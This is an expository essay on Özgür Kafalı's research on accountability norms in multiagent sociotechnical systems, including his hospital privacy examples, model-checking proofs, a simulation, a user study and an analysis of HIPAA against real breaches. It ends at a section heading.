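# Özgür Kafalı on norms and accountability for autonomous agents

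## What Kafalı means by norms and accountability

Özgür Kafalı is a computer scientist at the University of Kent who works on multiagent systems, security and privacy. A multiagent system is a set of autonomous agents that have their own aims and must deal with one another. In papers written with others, Kafalı proposes that the rules of such a system should state who is accountable to whom, and for what. Agents can break rules, and software can prevent only some breaches. The recurring example is a hospital, where physicians, patients and outside staff handle medical records under privacy law.

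According to his curriculum vitae, *Dr Özgür Kafalı*, Kafalı received his doctorate from Boğaziçi University in Istanbul in 2012, with a thesis on automated reasoning about exceptions (roughly, cases in which one agent's promise to another goes wrong) in commitment-based multiagent systems. After a post at Royal Holloway, University of London, he was a postdoctoral researcher at North Carolina State University from 2015 to 2017, and he became a lecturer at Kent in January 2018. His staff profile, *Özgür Kafalı*, gives his interest as "the human and social side of cyber security". He developed his account of norms at North Carolina State with Munindar Singh, a professor there, and Nirav Ajmeri, then a doctoral student. The three published it in joint technical papers that don't identify who contributed which ideas, so any statement of "Kafalı's view" is a reconstruction from joint work.

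### The parts of a norm

Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2016), in *Revani*, use "norm" to mean a conditional relationship between two parties that indicates which of them is accountable to the other. This is narrower than the everyday sense of an unwritten rule about how people behave. The party owed accountability can call on the other to answer for having met or broken the norm. They contrast this with earlier formulations that name the party who must comply but not the party it answers to.

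In *Desen*, Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2019) write each norm as `n(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)`, where `n` is the type of norm. The subject is the party the norm applies to, and the object is the party it is directed toward. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the outcome the norm is about.

A commitment requires its subject to bring about the consequent once the antecedent holds. In `c(physician, hospital, emergency, operate)`, a physician commits to operating on patients in an emergency and is accountable to the hospital for doing so. The commitment is conditional until an emergency "detaches" it, or brings it into force. The physician then satisfies the commitment by operating, or violates it by failing to operate in time. A commitment can also expire with nobody at fault if its antecedent becomes impossible. For example, a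 commitment that depends on a patient's consent expires when the patient is in no state to give it.

A prohibition requires its subject not to bring about the consequent while the antecedent holds. In `p(physician, hospital, true, share_PHI_thirdparty)`, the hospital forbids a physician from disclosing a patient's protected health information to third parties. The antecedent is "true", so the ban always applies, and the physician is accountable to the hospital. The patient is neither the subject nor the object of this norm, so it does not make the physician accountable to the patient. A designer who wants the patient to have a claim must add another norm. Kafalı and colleagues add one in which physicians commit to patients that they will honor requests for confidential communications.

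An authorization reverses who is accountable to whom. In `a(physician, hospital, consent, EHR ∨ operate)`, the hospital entitles a physician to open a patient's electronic health record (EHR), or to operate, once the patient has consented. The hospital is accountable to the physician, so it breaks the norm if the patient has consented and the physician still cannot open the record.

This makes an authorization closer to an entitlement than to a permission in ordinary deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, where a permission means only that an act is allowed. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2017) explicitly state in *KONT* that nobody can violate a permission, but the party that grants an authorization can violate it by failing to keep the authorized act possible. For example, a hospital violates an authorization if it locks out a physician who has consent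 to open a record, but the physician violates nothing by leaving the record unopened.

### Norms, mechanisms and the disclosure problem

A sociotechnical system combines people and organizations with software and machines. A hospital, with its staff, patients and computers, is one example. Kafalı and colleagues divide such a system into two tiers. The social tier contains the agents and their norms. The technical tier contains software components and mechanisms. A mechanism is a software control that makes an action possible or impossible under stated conditions. For example, a login screen makes it possible for users to log in by supplying a password. The system's specification consists of its norms, its mechanisms and assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can log in during a power failure.

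A designer can often place the same rule in either tier. Regimentation makes violating the rule technically impossible, while regulation leaves violation possible and holds someone accountable for it. Both terms come from 1993 work by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. For access to records, regimentation works well enough. The hospital's software can open a record only when the patient's consent is on file, and it can drop that condition when the government declares a national emergency.

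Once the physician has read the record, however, access control cannot stop her from telling a colleague or a neighbor about it. This is the main argument for norms. Kafalı and colleagues point out that a traditional specification omits the ban on disclosure because it has no place for a rule that software cannot carry out. The requirement still stands, and the remaining option is a prohibition that names who is accountable for breaking it.

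It seems safe to say that *some* requirements depend on what people choose to do, even if software becomes able to prevent more violations. *Desen* includes an alternative hospital design in which a plugin stops physicians from copying or downloading what is on their screens. The design still includes a prohibition on outside physicians in case the plugin fails, and no plugin can stop someone from disclosing information in a corridor conversation. How many requirements depend on people's choices varies by system.

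There are also reasons to prefer regulation where regimentation is feasible. Strict controls invite workarounds. A short session timeout interrupts a physician's work, and the physician may respond by storing the password in the browser, where someone can steal it. Some violations are also the right thing to do. Amit Chopra of Lancaster University and Singh give the example of a physician who exempts a child from immunization for a medical reason missing from the official list. The exemption breaks the rule but may save the child's life. In *From Social Machines to Social Protocols* (2016), they treat repeated violations of this kind as grounds for revising the rule. A system that made the exemption impossible would stop the physician from protecting the child and would prevent the violations that can lead to a better rule.

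But a party regulated by a norm can still do the harm. Kafalı and colleagues build this tradeoff into two rules of thumb for ranking designs, which they stipulate without measuring: a mechanism costs more to implement than a norm costs to enforce, and a norm being violated is a bigger risk than a mechanism malfunctioning.

Computer scientists ordinarily say that a system has "safety" if nothing bad ever happens and "liveness" if something good eventually does. Kafalı and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure either property when the parties are autonomous, so they redefine both in terms of accountability. Safety now means that nothing bad happens without someone being held to account. Liveness means that something good eventually gets done, unless someone is held to account for an infraction. The new safety is weaker than the usual kind, because a hospital that leaks a diagnosis still meets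 the definition if its administration answers for the leak. If nobody ever traces the leak, however, the hospital is unsafe, so the guarantee depends on how well violations can be detected and attributed.

### What came from Singh and Chopra

Most of this vocabulary is older than Kafalı's time in North Carolina. Singh developed it in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013) for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project whose members share underwater vehicles, buoys and sensors. No member has authority over the others, and Singh wanted a way for them to govern themselves that would outlast any particular technology. Singh proposed directed norms with the four parts described above and a fifth, the organization within which the norm arises. That organization hears complaints and can punish offenders, up to expelling them. Besides commitments,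 authorizations and prohibitions, Singh includes sanctions and powers as types of norm. A power is the ability to change other norms by declaration, as when an organization admits a member.

In Singh's example, the curator of a dataset may forbid a reader to publish the data on an outside website, but the project cannot stop the reader, because that happens outside its computers. Singh therefore regiments what happens inside the system and relies on prohibitions, each paired with a sanction, for what happens outside.

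Kafalı and his coauthors kept the four-part form and three of the five types. In *Revani*, *Kont* and *Desen*, they left out the surrounding organization as a part of the norm, and with it the norms for powers and sanctions. *Desen* lists sanctions as future work. As a result, their hospital norms specify to whom a physician is accountable, but not what the hospital may do if the physician's account is unsatisfactory.

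Authorization also means something different in Kafalı's papers than in Singh's account. Suppose an owner authorizes a colleague to use an instrument between seven and nine in the evening. In Singh's account, the colleague violates the authorization by using the instrument at ten. In Kafalı's papers, the owner violates it by keeping the instrument locked at eight, and stopping the colleague from using it at ten requires a separate prohibition or a lock. This change is not Kafalı's alone, since Chopra and Singh, writing in the same year as *Revani*, also treat an authorization as something the authorized party may expect of the authorizing one.

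Kafalı's other main source is what Chopra and Singh call interaction-oriented software engineering. Conventional engineering specifies a machine that everyone must work through. Chopra and Singh instead specify what the participants may expect of one another and let each participant build or buy whatever software it likes. A car insurance example, used earlier in *Protos* (Chopra, Dalpiaz and colleagues, 2014), shows the difference. An insurer wants to approve any replacement part that costs more than $500. A conventional system disables the order button until it has a record of the approval, so a mechanic with an urgent repair has to wait if the approver is on holiday. Under Chopra and Singh's approach, the mechanic commits to the insurer to get approval first. The mechanic can still order early, but may lose money if the insurer then refuses. Chopra and Singh also insist that every requirement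 be an expectation for which some role is accountable. A rule that only requires records to come after requests doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't specify which party is at fault when they come in the wrong order.

Kafalı and his coauthors added the technical tier. Interaction-oriented engineering deliberately keeps operational detail out of the specification, and Kafalı and colleagues note that *Protos* formalizes commitments but not mechanisms and offers no automated verification. Their own formal frameworks represent both norms and mechanisms, so a designer can check the two together against a hospital's requirements. *Desen* also lets the designer move a rule from one tier to the other.

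### Finding out why a commitment failed

Holding someone to account requires knowing what went wrong, a problem Kafalı had worked on before he joined Singh. The University of Kent's *Publications by Dr Özgür Kafalı* lists several papers from 2010 to 2012 on detecting and diagnosing exceptions in commitments and contracts. He wrote them in various combinations with his doctoral supervisor Pınar Yolum and with Paolo Torroni, Federico Chesani and Francesca Toni. The subtitle of one 2010 paper, *What Happened to My Commitment?*, names two possible diagnoses, misalignment and misbehavior. Parties are misaligned when they have different views of what one promised the other, or of whether the promise is in force. Misbehavior is a failure to do what the promise required.

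Suppose the hospital administration declares an emergency at noon and the message never reaches the surgeon. The administration's records show that she violated a commitment to operate, while her own show that the commitment never came into force. Treating her as though she had refused would be unjust and would leave the paging system broken. Such disagreements can always arise in Singh's design because each agent keeps a local record of which norms are in force.

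Delegation makes it harder to find out who is responsible for a broken commitment. If a surgeon hands a case to a colleague who never arrives, the hospital has to trace who delegated the commitment to whom before it knows whom to ask. Kafalı and Torroni published work on monitoring delegated commitments in 2011 and returned to the subject in 2018 with a system called *Comodo*.

*Desen* does not take up this earlier work. Its model has a single shared state of the world, in which a norm is either violated or not, so it cannot represent two parties whose records differ. This simplification is reasonable for checking a design in advance. In a running system, someone would have to do the diagnosis before anyone could fairly be asked to answer for a violation.

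### Who counts as an agent

Kafalı and colleagues use "agent" to mean a computational entity that represents a stakeholder. Readers familiar with current discussions of AI may instead take it to mean a program that plans and acts on its own. The agents in the main example are a physician, an outside physician, a hospital, a patient and the patient's family. Software components belong to the technical tier, and Kafalı and colleagues describe them as nonautonomous.

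Earlier work takes an even firmer position. Singh calls an agent a "computational surrogate" of a principal, the person or organization it acts for. The agent is autonomous with respect to other agents, but not its principal. Chopra and Singh restrict accountability to principals. For example, a patient can sue a nurse or the manufacturer of a needle, but not the needle.

According to his curriculum vitae, Kafalı attended a 2018 seminar on the responsibility of autonomous systems at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings. In the organizers' report, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems (Dagstuhl Seminar 18171)*, Dastani, Dix and colleagues (2018) call it crucial to determine which agents or groups of agents are accountable when someone violates a norm.

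Applying the hospital framework to such a machine still requires extending it, however, and the extension is not straightforward. One could treat an AI system as a surrogate and hold its owner or operator accountable, which would leave the framework nearly intact. But this fits poorly with Singh's assumption that a surrogate has no autonomy from its principal, especially when the system does something its operator neither ordered nor foresaw. Placing the system in the technical tier conflicts with the description of that tier as nonautonomous. Making the system a party to norms in its own right would require an account of how a machine can be accountable to anybody, which Chopra and Singh's restriction rules out.

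## What the formal models prove and what they assume

Kafalı and colleagues want designers to be able to check a set of norms before anyone works under it. Their check extends a test that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, set out in a 1997 paper called "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". In *Desen*, Kafalı and colleagues write the test as:

`A, M ⊨ R`

Assumptions about the world (A) and the software's mechanisms (M) must together entail the requirements (R), which means that R holds whenever A and M do. For example, if the hospital's software opens a record only when the patient's consent is on file, and nobody files a consent that the patient didn't give, then nobody opens a record through the software without consent. According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), Zave and Jackson regard the work on requirements as complete once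 the engineer has found a suitable set of assumptions and a specification. The remaining work is largely the technical task of building the software.

Software can't enforce a rule against gossiping about patients, so the designer can't list it under M and can only list it under A, as an assumption. According to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the 1997 paper, an assumption states how the world already is, whatever the software does. A rule that physicians are supposed to follow therefore becomes a claim about how they actually behave. If the claim is false, the requirement can fail even though the specification looks correct. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) stresses this danger for domain assumptions in general.

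Kafalı and colleagues gave norms (N) a place of their own, first in *Revani* and then in *Desen*:

`A, M, N ⊨ R`

The designer now looks for mechanisms and norms that meet the requirements, provided the software works as specified, the assumptions are true and the parties follow their norms. The rule against gossip can now go under N, but the proof still depends on physicians following it.

### Checking every possible future

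Kafalı and colleagues run the test with a model checker, a program that works through every possible course of events in a finite model and reports any that breaks a stated property. The model is a tree that starts from an initial state. Each event leads to a new state, and the tree branches wherever more than one event could happen next.

Kafalı and colleagues illustrate this in *Revani* with a physician at a shared computer. The requirement is that anyone who opens a patient's record must eventually log out. They write it in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about branching time:

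`AG(EHR → AF ¬LOGGED_IN)`

Here `A` means "on all branches" (not the A for assumptions), `G` means "at every point" and `F` means "at some point". The formula holds if, whenever the physician has opened a record, every branch from there on includes a point at which she is logged out. In the example, after logging in, the physician can log out at once, open a record and log out, open a record and do something else before logging out, or open a record and never log out. The first three branches satisfy the requirement, the first because she never opened a record. The fourth is a counterexample, and one is enough for the design to fail. If the physician commits to logging out after opening a record, and the designer keeps only the branches on which she honors the commitment, the fourth branch disappears and the requirement holds.

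Requirements that something be *allowed* use the letter `E`, for "on at least one branch", which makes them easy to satisfy. When a hospital must allow physicians to inform families in a disaster, a design passes if a physician does so in at least one possible future. A hospital where this happens routinely and one where it almost never happens both satisfy the formula.

### Repairing the emergency rules

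*Desen*'s main example is a hospital that has brought in outside physicians during a national emergency. Kafalı and colleagues assume that patients can't give consent. The requirements come from US privacy law. One, the disclosure requirement, is that nobody may share a patient's information with third parties without the patient's consent. Another, the sharing requirement, is that physicians must be allowed to inform the patient's family without consent in a national emergency.

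The hospital starts with a single broad prohibition, in which `¬` means "not" and `∨` means "or":

`p(physician, hospital, ¬consent, share_PHI_thirdparty ∨ share_PHI_outside_physician ∨ share_PHI_family)`

This satisfies the disclosure requirement but fails the sharing requirement, because a physician who obeys the prohibition can never speak to the family of an unconscious patient. The hospital therefore has to weaken the prohibition.

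Kafalı and colleagues define one prohibition as stronger than another if it is in force whenever the other is and forbids everything the other forbids. If two prohibitions have the same subject and object, the one with antecedent `r` and consequent `u` is stronger than the one with antecedent `s` and consequent `v` if and only if `s ⊢ r` and `v ⊢ u`, where `⊢` means "logically implies". Anyone who obeys the stronger prohibition also obeys the weaker one. A commitment is stronger than another if it is in force whenever the other is and requires everything the other requires. For example, a commitment to operate and do clinic duty at all times is stronger than a commitment to operate in emergencies. A stronger authorization is more permissive, so it may well make records less secure, as Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge.

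The repair splits the broad ban into three, one for each kind of recipient. The ban on telling third parties is unchanged, but the bans on telling outside physicians and family now apply only when there is no emergency. Physicians can therefore talk to families in an emergency, and the sharing requirement is met.

But no norm applies to the outside physicians, who now have patients' information. The disclosure requirement, which held at the start, therefore fails. Kafalı and colleagues add a fourth prohibition, which bars outside physicians from ever disclosing patients' information to third parties, and both requirements then hold.

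A third requirement is that patients can request confidential communications in ordinary times but cannot during a national emergency. The model checker found that the initial design allowed these requests during emergencies, because the hospital had authorized patients to make them at any time. Limiting the authorization to nonemergencies fixed the problem.

The example gives a good reason to check norms together, since relaxing one rule opened a gap that a designer could miss by reviewing the rules one at a time. However, the bans on staff physicians and on outside physicians use the same proposition, `share_PHI_thirdparty`, which doesn't record who disclosed the information. Taken literally, the staff physicians' ban is satisfied only if nobody has disclosed anything without consent, so the fourth prohibition adds nothing to the proof. The reason for adding it comes from the verbal description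 of the hospital, not the notation. Separate propositions for the two kinds of physician would solve this. The fourth prohibition also goes further than the law requires in the example, because it applies even when the patient has consented.

### Moving a rule between software and staff

Kafalı and colleagues use the term "patterns" for changes such as splitting or weakening a norm. Two other patterns, Normify and Mechanize, move a rule between the technical tier and the social tier.

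Normify loosens a mechanism and adds a commitment to make up for it. Suppose a hospital's computers log physicians out after 15 minutes of inactivity. The hospital extends the limit to two hours, and physicians commit to logging out before they leave a computer unattended. The designer must also add the assumption that physicians are trustworthy.

The Mechanize pattern replaces a norm with a mechanism. For example, if physicians had a commitment to clear the cache after using a public computer, a plugin can clear it for them. The pattern then adds a prohibition on removing the plugin, so the hospital depends less on its staff's behavior but still relies on them not to remove it.

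Kafalı and colleagues' second solution to the emergency begins with Mechanize, which replaces the broad prohibition with a plugin that blocks sharing without consent. This design does not seem to meet the sharing requirement, because the plugin blocks sharing with family whenever consent is missing, consent is always missing in an emergency, and none of the published steps relaxes the block. Perhaps a physician could still phone the family, since the plugin only stops her from copying or downloading what is on her screen, but the formal mechanism has no such exception.

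With many patterns available, a designer has to search for a good sequence of them. Kafalı and colleagues treat this search as a planning problem. It starts from a design that fails some requirement and applies one pattern at each step. The model checker tests each resulting design until one passes. Other things equal, they prefer solutions with fewer steps, because organizations resist drastic change. They derived the patterns from healthcare law and practice, and say that the collection isn't exhaustive.

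*Revani* presents a tool that suggests revisions. The tool is sound, meaning that any revision it suggests for a requirement satisfies that requirement, but it is not complete, meaning that it may fail to find a revision even when one exists. Kafalı and colleagues also assume, without checking, that the requirements are consistent with one another. So if the tool finds nothing, the designer can't tell whether it missed a solution or whether the requirements contradict each other and no solution exists.

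Later work by others addresses the second possibility. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) presents a tool for finding faults in the requirements themselves. Its evaluation used nine case studies, including a robot that helps people dress and an AI-supported system that directs patients through emergency-department triage. For each case, one or two technical stakeholders wrote the requirements with one to four nontechnical ones.

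### Scoring a strict hospital and a relaxed one

Of two designs that pass every test, one may still be better than the other. *Kont* is a framework for comparing designs on liveness and safety. Kafalı and colleagues redefine liveness to mean that either the good outcome happens or someone is held to account, and safety to mean that either the bad outcome is avoided or someone is held to account.

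The formal comparison ranks designs by the norms they contain, regardless of how often anyone follows those norms. Roughly, one design is at least as live as another if it includes every commitment to a desired outcome that the other includes, and at least as safe if it includes every prohibition on an undesired one. A norm counts only if its antecedent can come true, which depends on the situation. For instance, patients can't consent in a medical emergency, and physicians can't authenticate when the server is down. Kafalı and colleagues also give patterns for making a design more live or safer by adding stronger commitments or prohibitions.

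To put numbers on the tradeoff, Kafalı and colleagues compare two designs for a hospital that performs surgery. The strict design never lets outside physicians operate, while the relaxed design lets them operate outside regular practice. They use two formulas:

`liveness = supported procedures / all procedures`

`safety = 1 − (procedures by outside physicians / supported procedures)`

An ideal design with no constraints would support 48 procedures. The results were as follows.

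| Situation | Procedures supported (strict, relaxed) | Liveness (strict, relaxed) | Safety (strict, relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | 9, 9 | 0.19, 0.19 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Medical emergency | 5, 35 | 0.10, 0.73 | 1.00, 0.14 |
| Server failure | 0, 10 | 0.00, 0.21 | 1.00, 0.00 |

In the emergency, the strict design supports 5 of the 48 procedures (5/48 = 0.10) and the relaxed design supports 35 (35/48 = 0.73). The relaxed design's safety score of 0.14 implies that outside physicians perform 30 of its 35 procedures, since 1 − 30/35 = 0.14. That leaves five for the hospital's own physicians, the same number as under the strict design. Relaxing the rules therefore adds 30 procedures, apparently without displacing the original five, but lowers the safety score from perfect to nearly the minimum.

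This happens because the score treats every operation by an outside physician as a bad outcome. It doesn't measure accountability, although accountability is central to *Kont*'s definition of safety. The relaxed hospital would score 0.14 whether it could trace and question every outside physician or had no idea who they were. In the server failure, the strict design supports no procedures, so the formula divides zero by zero, yet the reported score is a perfect 1.00.

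Kafalı and colleagues call the scores heuristic and say that they corroborate the theory. I​n my view that overstates it.

 The theory compares commitments and prohibitions, whereas the scores count operations, so the two could agree in this example and come apart in another.

### What happens when someone breaks a norm

*Desen* defines a design as correct if the assumptions are consistent, all the norms can be satisfied at once, and the requirement holds on every path that starts from a state in which all the norms are satisfied. Kafalı and colleagues discard states that contain a violated norm. The proof therefore shows what follows if everyone complies, and a hospital could have a correct design even if its physicians leak records every day.

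The condition may exclude more than violations. *Desen*'s translation for the model checker counts an authorization as satisfied only once its subject has done what was authorized. Taken literally, this means the test skips states in which a patient was allowed to request confidential communications but didn't.

The emergency example also assumes compliance. Two of its assumptions are that trustworthy parties keep their commitments and obey their prohibitions, and two more are that physicians and outside physicians are trustworthy. The claim about how physicians behave is therefore under A again, as the classical test required. These assumptions about trust apply to whole roles, so a designer can't specify that one physician is trustworthy and another is not. Kafalı and colleagues leave distinctions between individuals to future work.

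For the disclosure requirement, the proof comes close to restating its premises. It assumes that no physician passes on information without consent and concludes that no third party receives it without consent. The proof is more informative about the sharing and confidentiality requirements, where the problem was that the hospital's own rules were too broad.

*Revani* has a second setting that keeps the violating branches in the model, so a designer can find out which requirements fail when someone breaks a particular norm. If the physician breaks her commitment to log out, for example, the model checker returns the branch on which the session stays open. These results help the designer decide which norms need a mechanism as a backup, but they don't show how the hospital would discover a violation or respond to it.

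*NANE* (Kafalı, Singh and Williams, 2016) examines violations in more detail. It takes the events mentioned in a norm, lists every sequence they could form, removes the impossible ones and marks those that break the norm. A ban on opening a record without consent involves two events, consent and access, which form five sequences, including the one in which neither occurs. Two of the five are violations: access alone, and access followed by consent.

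The same definitions can then be run against a log. In a made-up three-day log, the method flags a physician for opening one patient's record hours before the patient consented, opening another's with no consent at all, and taking four hours to log out afterward.

Kafalı and colleagues state several limits of their method. If the analyst leaves out a norm, the method can't detect breaches of it. Some violations are justified, such as opening a record without consent to save a life, and the method may flag these as misuse. It also examines one norm at a time. In their opening example, Alice, a physician, leaves the room without ending her session, and Don, a nurse, uses it to read his neighbor's record. Alice's lapse makes Don's violation possible, but listing violations separately for each norm doesn't show the connection. The hospital's log would presumably record the access under Alice's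 name, so the hospital might hold the wrong person accountable.

Other researchers have asked how much compliance a system needs. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, consider the possibility that some agents in any real system will not comply. In *Robust Normative Systems*, the same three study which agents, and what proportion of them, must comply for a set of norms to work. The answer would differ among the hospital's requirements. A single physician can break the disclosure requirement, but the hospital may still be able to treat everyone if a few physicians fail to turn up. *Desen*'s all-or-nothing condition can't express this difference. *Formal Frameworks for Verifying Normative Multi-agent Systems* also rejects the assumption that agents know the norms or obey them, and proposes verifying systems against different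 types of compliance.

Another option is to judge behavior as it happens. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), an AI judge receives a report against an agent, along with the norms, the agent's recent actions and the reporter's reason. The judge gives a score of 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 for no violation. It is instructed to ignore unstated norms, so a missing norm is as much of a problem here as in *NANE*.

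Detecting a violation does not settle what should happen next. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) presents one way to model sanctions formally. A sanctioning norm consists of a condition, a set of actions and the penalties for taking those actions while the condition holds. Agents can still take the penalised actions. In one example, agents who can change the state of their system only by cooperating are fined for failing to cooperate.

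Kafalı and colleagues write in *Kont* that sanctions would compensate for violations and deter them, but there too they leave sanctions to future work. Their models therefore can't show whether being accountable to the hospital gives a physician any reason to keep a diagnosis confidential.

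## Evidence from simulation, a user study and data breaches

The formal proofs assume that everyone follows the norms. Kafalı and colleagues built a simulation for *Desen* to see how designs perform when people break those norms.

### A simulated hospital

The simulated community has 100 residents and one hospital. At each time step, residents may fall ill, and their health declines until a physician treats them. During an outbreak, every new illness is critical. If average health falls below 75 out of 100, the community declares an emergency and the hospital calls in outside physicians.

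Five designs handle the same three requirements. Physicians must never publish patients' information online, and in an emergency they may share it with outside physicians and with families. The norm-based design uses norms for all three, the mechanism-based design uses software for all three, and the mixed design uses software to block online publication and norms for the rest. The last two designs combine answers from participants in a user study, some of whom had access to *Desen*'s design patterns.

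Kafalı and colleagues ran each design three times in each of eight settings, for 10,000 steps. The settings differed in the number of physicians, the frequency of illness and outbreaks, and the reliability of the outside physicians or the software. The averages were as follows.

| Design | Unauthorized disclosures | Residents alive | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based | 0.97 | 56.91 | 44.97 |
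| Mechanism-based | None | 34.48 | 28.11 |
| Mixed | 0.19 | 59.15 | 46.65 |
| Participants with patterns | 0.95 | 61.71 | 48.75 |
| Participants without patterns | 0.97 | 57.63 | 45.55 |

The article's appendix swaps the labels of the last two columns. The labels above come from the main text and are probably correct. If dead residents count as having zero health, average health can't exceed the number of residents alive, and with these labels it doesn't in any setting.

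The mixed design had significantly fewer disclosures than the norm-based one. When Kafalı and colleagues tested all five designs together, they found a difference in survival, but no two designs differed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Still, the mechanism-based design had the lowest survival in all eight settings, so its poor result is unlikely to be pure chance. Most of the gap between it and the norm-based design comes from the four settings with frequent illness and outbreaks, where on average about 26 residents survived under the mechanism-based design and about 68 under the norm-based one. In the other four settings, the averages were 43 and 46.

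Kafalı and colleagues attribute the deaths to software that was unavailable when a critically ill patient needed treatment, which can't happen in the other designs. Since patients in this model can die from software failures but not from norm violations, which only leak information, a comparison of survivors was always likely to favor norms.

Kafalı and colleagues also chose how often the simulated physicians comply with their norms. The hospital's own physicians comply 90% of the time, and outside physicians comply 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the setting. The software is available 70% or 90% of the time. The prospect of being held to account doesn't affect whether a simulated physician complies, so the simulation can show the effects of a given compliance rate but can't show that accountability produces compliance.

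The design with the most survivors probably owes its lead to a norm that commits physicians to informing families in an emergency. Under the other participants' design, physicians wait for the family to ask. In the simulation, a critically ill patient may recover sooner if the family knows about the illness. But the leading design also authorizes physicians to inform families at all times, which makes the hospital accountable for keeping this possible, and prohibits them from doing so outside emergencies. A design can evidently do well in the simulation even if its norms contradict each other.

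Another odd result is that, under the norm-based design, more residents survive when illness and outbreaks are frequent than when they are rare, perhaps because emergencies bring in extra physicians. Kafalı and colleagues say they wanted to compare designs, not model healthcare realistically, so it would be unwise to read the survival figures as predictions about hospitals.

### Designers with and without patterns

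For the user study, Kafalı and colleagues divided 32 computer science graduate students into two groups with similar experience. Everyone received a tutorial on norms, and one group also received a guide to the design patterns. Participants then used pen and paper to revise faulty sets of norms for three scenarios, two about medical records and one about access to rooms and exams in a university building.

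Kafalı and Ajmeri wrote a model answer for each scenario and graded the participants against it. Coverage is the fraction of the model answer's norms that a participant stated. Correctness is the fraction of the participant's norms that appear in the model answer.

| Participants | Coverage (with patterns, without) | Correctness (with patterns, without) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65%, 62% | 67%, 62% |
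| No knowledge of norms | 75%, 61% | 78%, 58% |
| No industry experience in modeling | 76%, 56% | 79%, 57% |

Across all participants, none of the differences between the two groups was significant, including the difference in time. Participants with patterns took 63 minutes on average, compared with 58 for the other group, though they did take significantly longer on the first scenario. Among inexperienced participants, both correctness and coverage were higher with patterns, but only the gains in correctness were significant.

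The result for novices is encouraging but tentative. Only 40% of the participants, about a dozen people across both groups, were unfamiliar with norms, and Kafalı and colleagues report no correction for their fifteen comparisons. The more experienced participants probably did slightly worse with the patterns, since the novices' large gains nearly vanish in the overall average. The patterns may hinder people who already have their own method, or the novices' gains may be partly due to chance.

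Both groups wrote norms, so the study tests the patterns, not whether norms work better than other ways of writing requirements. Kafalı and colleagues take the decent scores in both groups as a sign that norms are a promising way to capture requirements. Without a group that used plain English or ordinary access-control rules, it's hard to say whether 62% is good. Because the model answers were sets of norms, a participant with a different but valid solution would have lost marks.

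### Comparing a privacy law with real breaches

In his lecture slides *AI for Privacy*, Kafalı (2017) writes that data breaches are worth studying because they "contain clues about vulnerabilities and how to mitigate them". Many breaches are available to study because US law requires the Department of Health and Human Services to publish every breach of unsecured health information that affects 500 or more people.

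In *How Good is a Security Policy against Real Breaches?*, Kafalı, Jones and colleagues (2017) used 1,577 of these reports to look for gaps in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law. They classified all the reports but compared only 40 sampled breaches with the law. For each sampled breach, two student researchers wrote down the norm that someone had violated, identified the most relevant HIPAA clause and expressed that clause as a norm.

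A program then scored each pair of norms from 0 to 1 by comparing their subjects, objects, antecedents and consequents. It used a taxonomy of healthcare concepts, in which "physician" is closer to "healthcare worker" than to "hacker". When the clause logically covered the violated norm, the program gave the antecedent and consequent full marks, and the rest of the score depended on how well the subjects and objects matched.

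The average score was 65%, which Kafalı and colleagues call HIPAA's coverage. This figure is an average degree of similarity, not the share of breaches that the law covers, so it could be 65% even if the law fully covered none of them.

| Type of breach | Number sampled | Coverage | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 78% | Malicious |
| Theft | 15 | 87% | Malicious |
| Loss | 5 | 40% | Accidental |
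| Unauthorized access or disclosure | 10 | 32% | Accidental |
| Improper disposal | 3 | 83% | Accidental |

Weighted by the number of cases, coverage is about 84% for malicious misuse and 43% for accidental misuse. Kafalı and colleagues call the gap for accidental misuse "significantly larger", but they report no statistical test, and improper disposal does not fit the pattern.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. In one breach, an employee emailed a questionnaire to patients without hiding their names from one another. The researchers wrote the violated norm as a commitment to use blind copy, and the closest HIPAA clause, which permits disclosing a patient's information to that patient, as an authorization. The pair scored 0.001 because the program gives norms of different types a score near zero. Yet the clause seems at least relevant to a case in which other patients received the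 information. If the researchers had written both norms as prohibitions on telling anyone else, the score would have been much higher.

The objects of the paired norms (the parties owed accountability) matched perfectly on average. Kafalı's norms differ from simpler rules in naming that party, but doing so revealed no gaps here. The largest mismatch was in the consequents, which state what people must do or avoid.

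Of the 1,530 breaches with enough information to classify, Kafalı and colleagues count 669 (44%) as accidental and 861 (56%) as malicious. They conclude that regulating how people interact matters as much as securing software. The split depends heavily on how they classify breaches. They define malicious misuse as attacks by outsiders and accidental misuse as insider attacks or human error. But they also describe theft as an employee passing records to outsiders, and they count all 642 thefts as malicious. If those thefts counted as insider attacks, the accidental share would rise to 86%, though many of the breaches in it would be deliberate.

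The mix of breaches has also changed. Hacking accounted for 12% of the reports in the 2017 study. *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) reports that hacking became the leading cause of healthcare breaches in 2017. *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* counts 6,612 breaches from October 2009 to December 2025, of which 55% were hacking or other IT incidents. Loss, improper disposal and unauthorized access or disclosure together made up 27%.

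This suggests that better coverage may not mean fewer breaches, since hacking was one of the better-covered categories. Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge that possibility. In their opening example, patients' records leaked in 2010 because nobody had erased the hard drives of discarded photocopiers. HIPAA already required policies for disposing of such media. A more detailed rule might have helped, or staff might have ignored it as well.

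Breach records can reveal gaps in written norms, such as a kind of mistake that no clause describes, but they can't show whether filling a gap would have prevented the breach. They have no information about hospitals that had the same rules and no breach. A better test would compare breach rates before and after a rule changed, ideally alongside rates at similar organizations that the change didn't affect.

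### Asking crowd workers what went wrong

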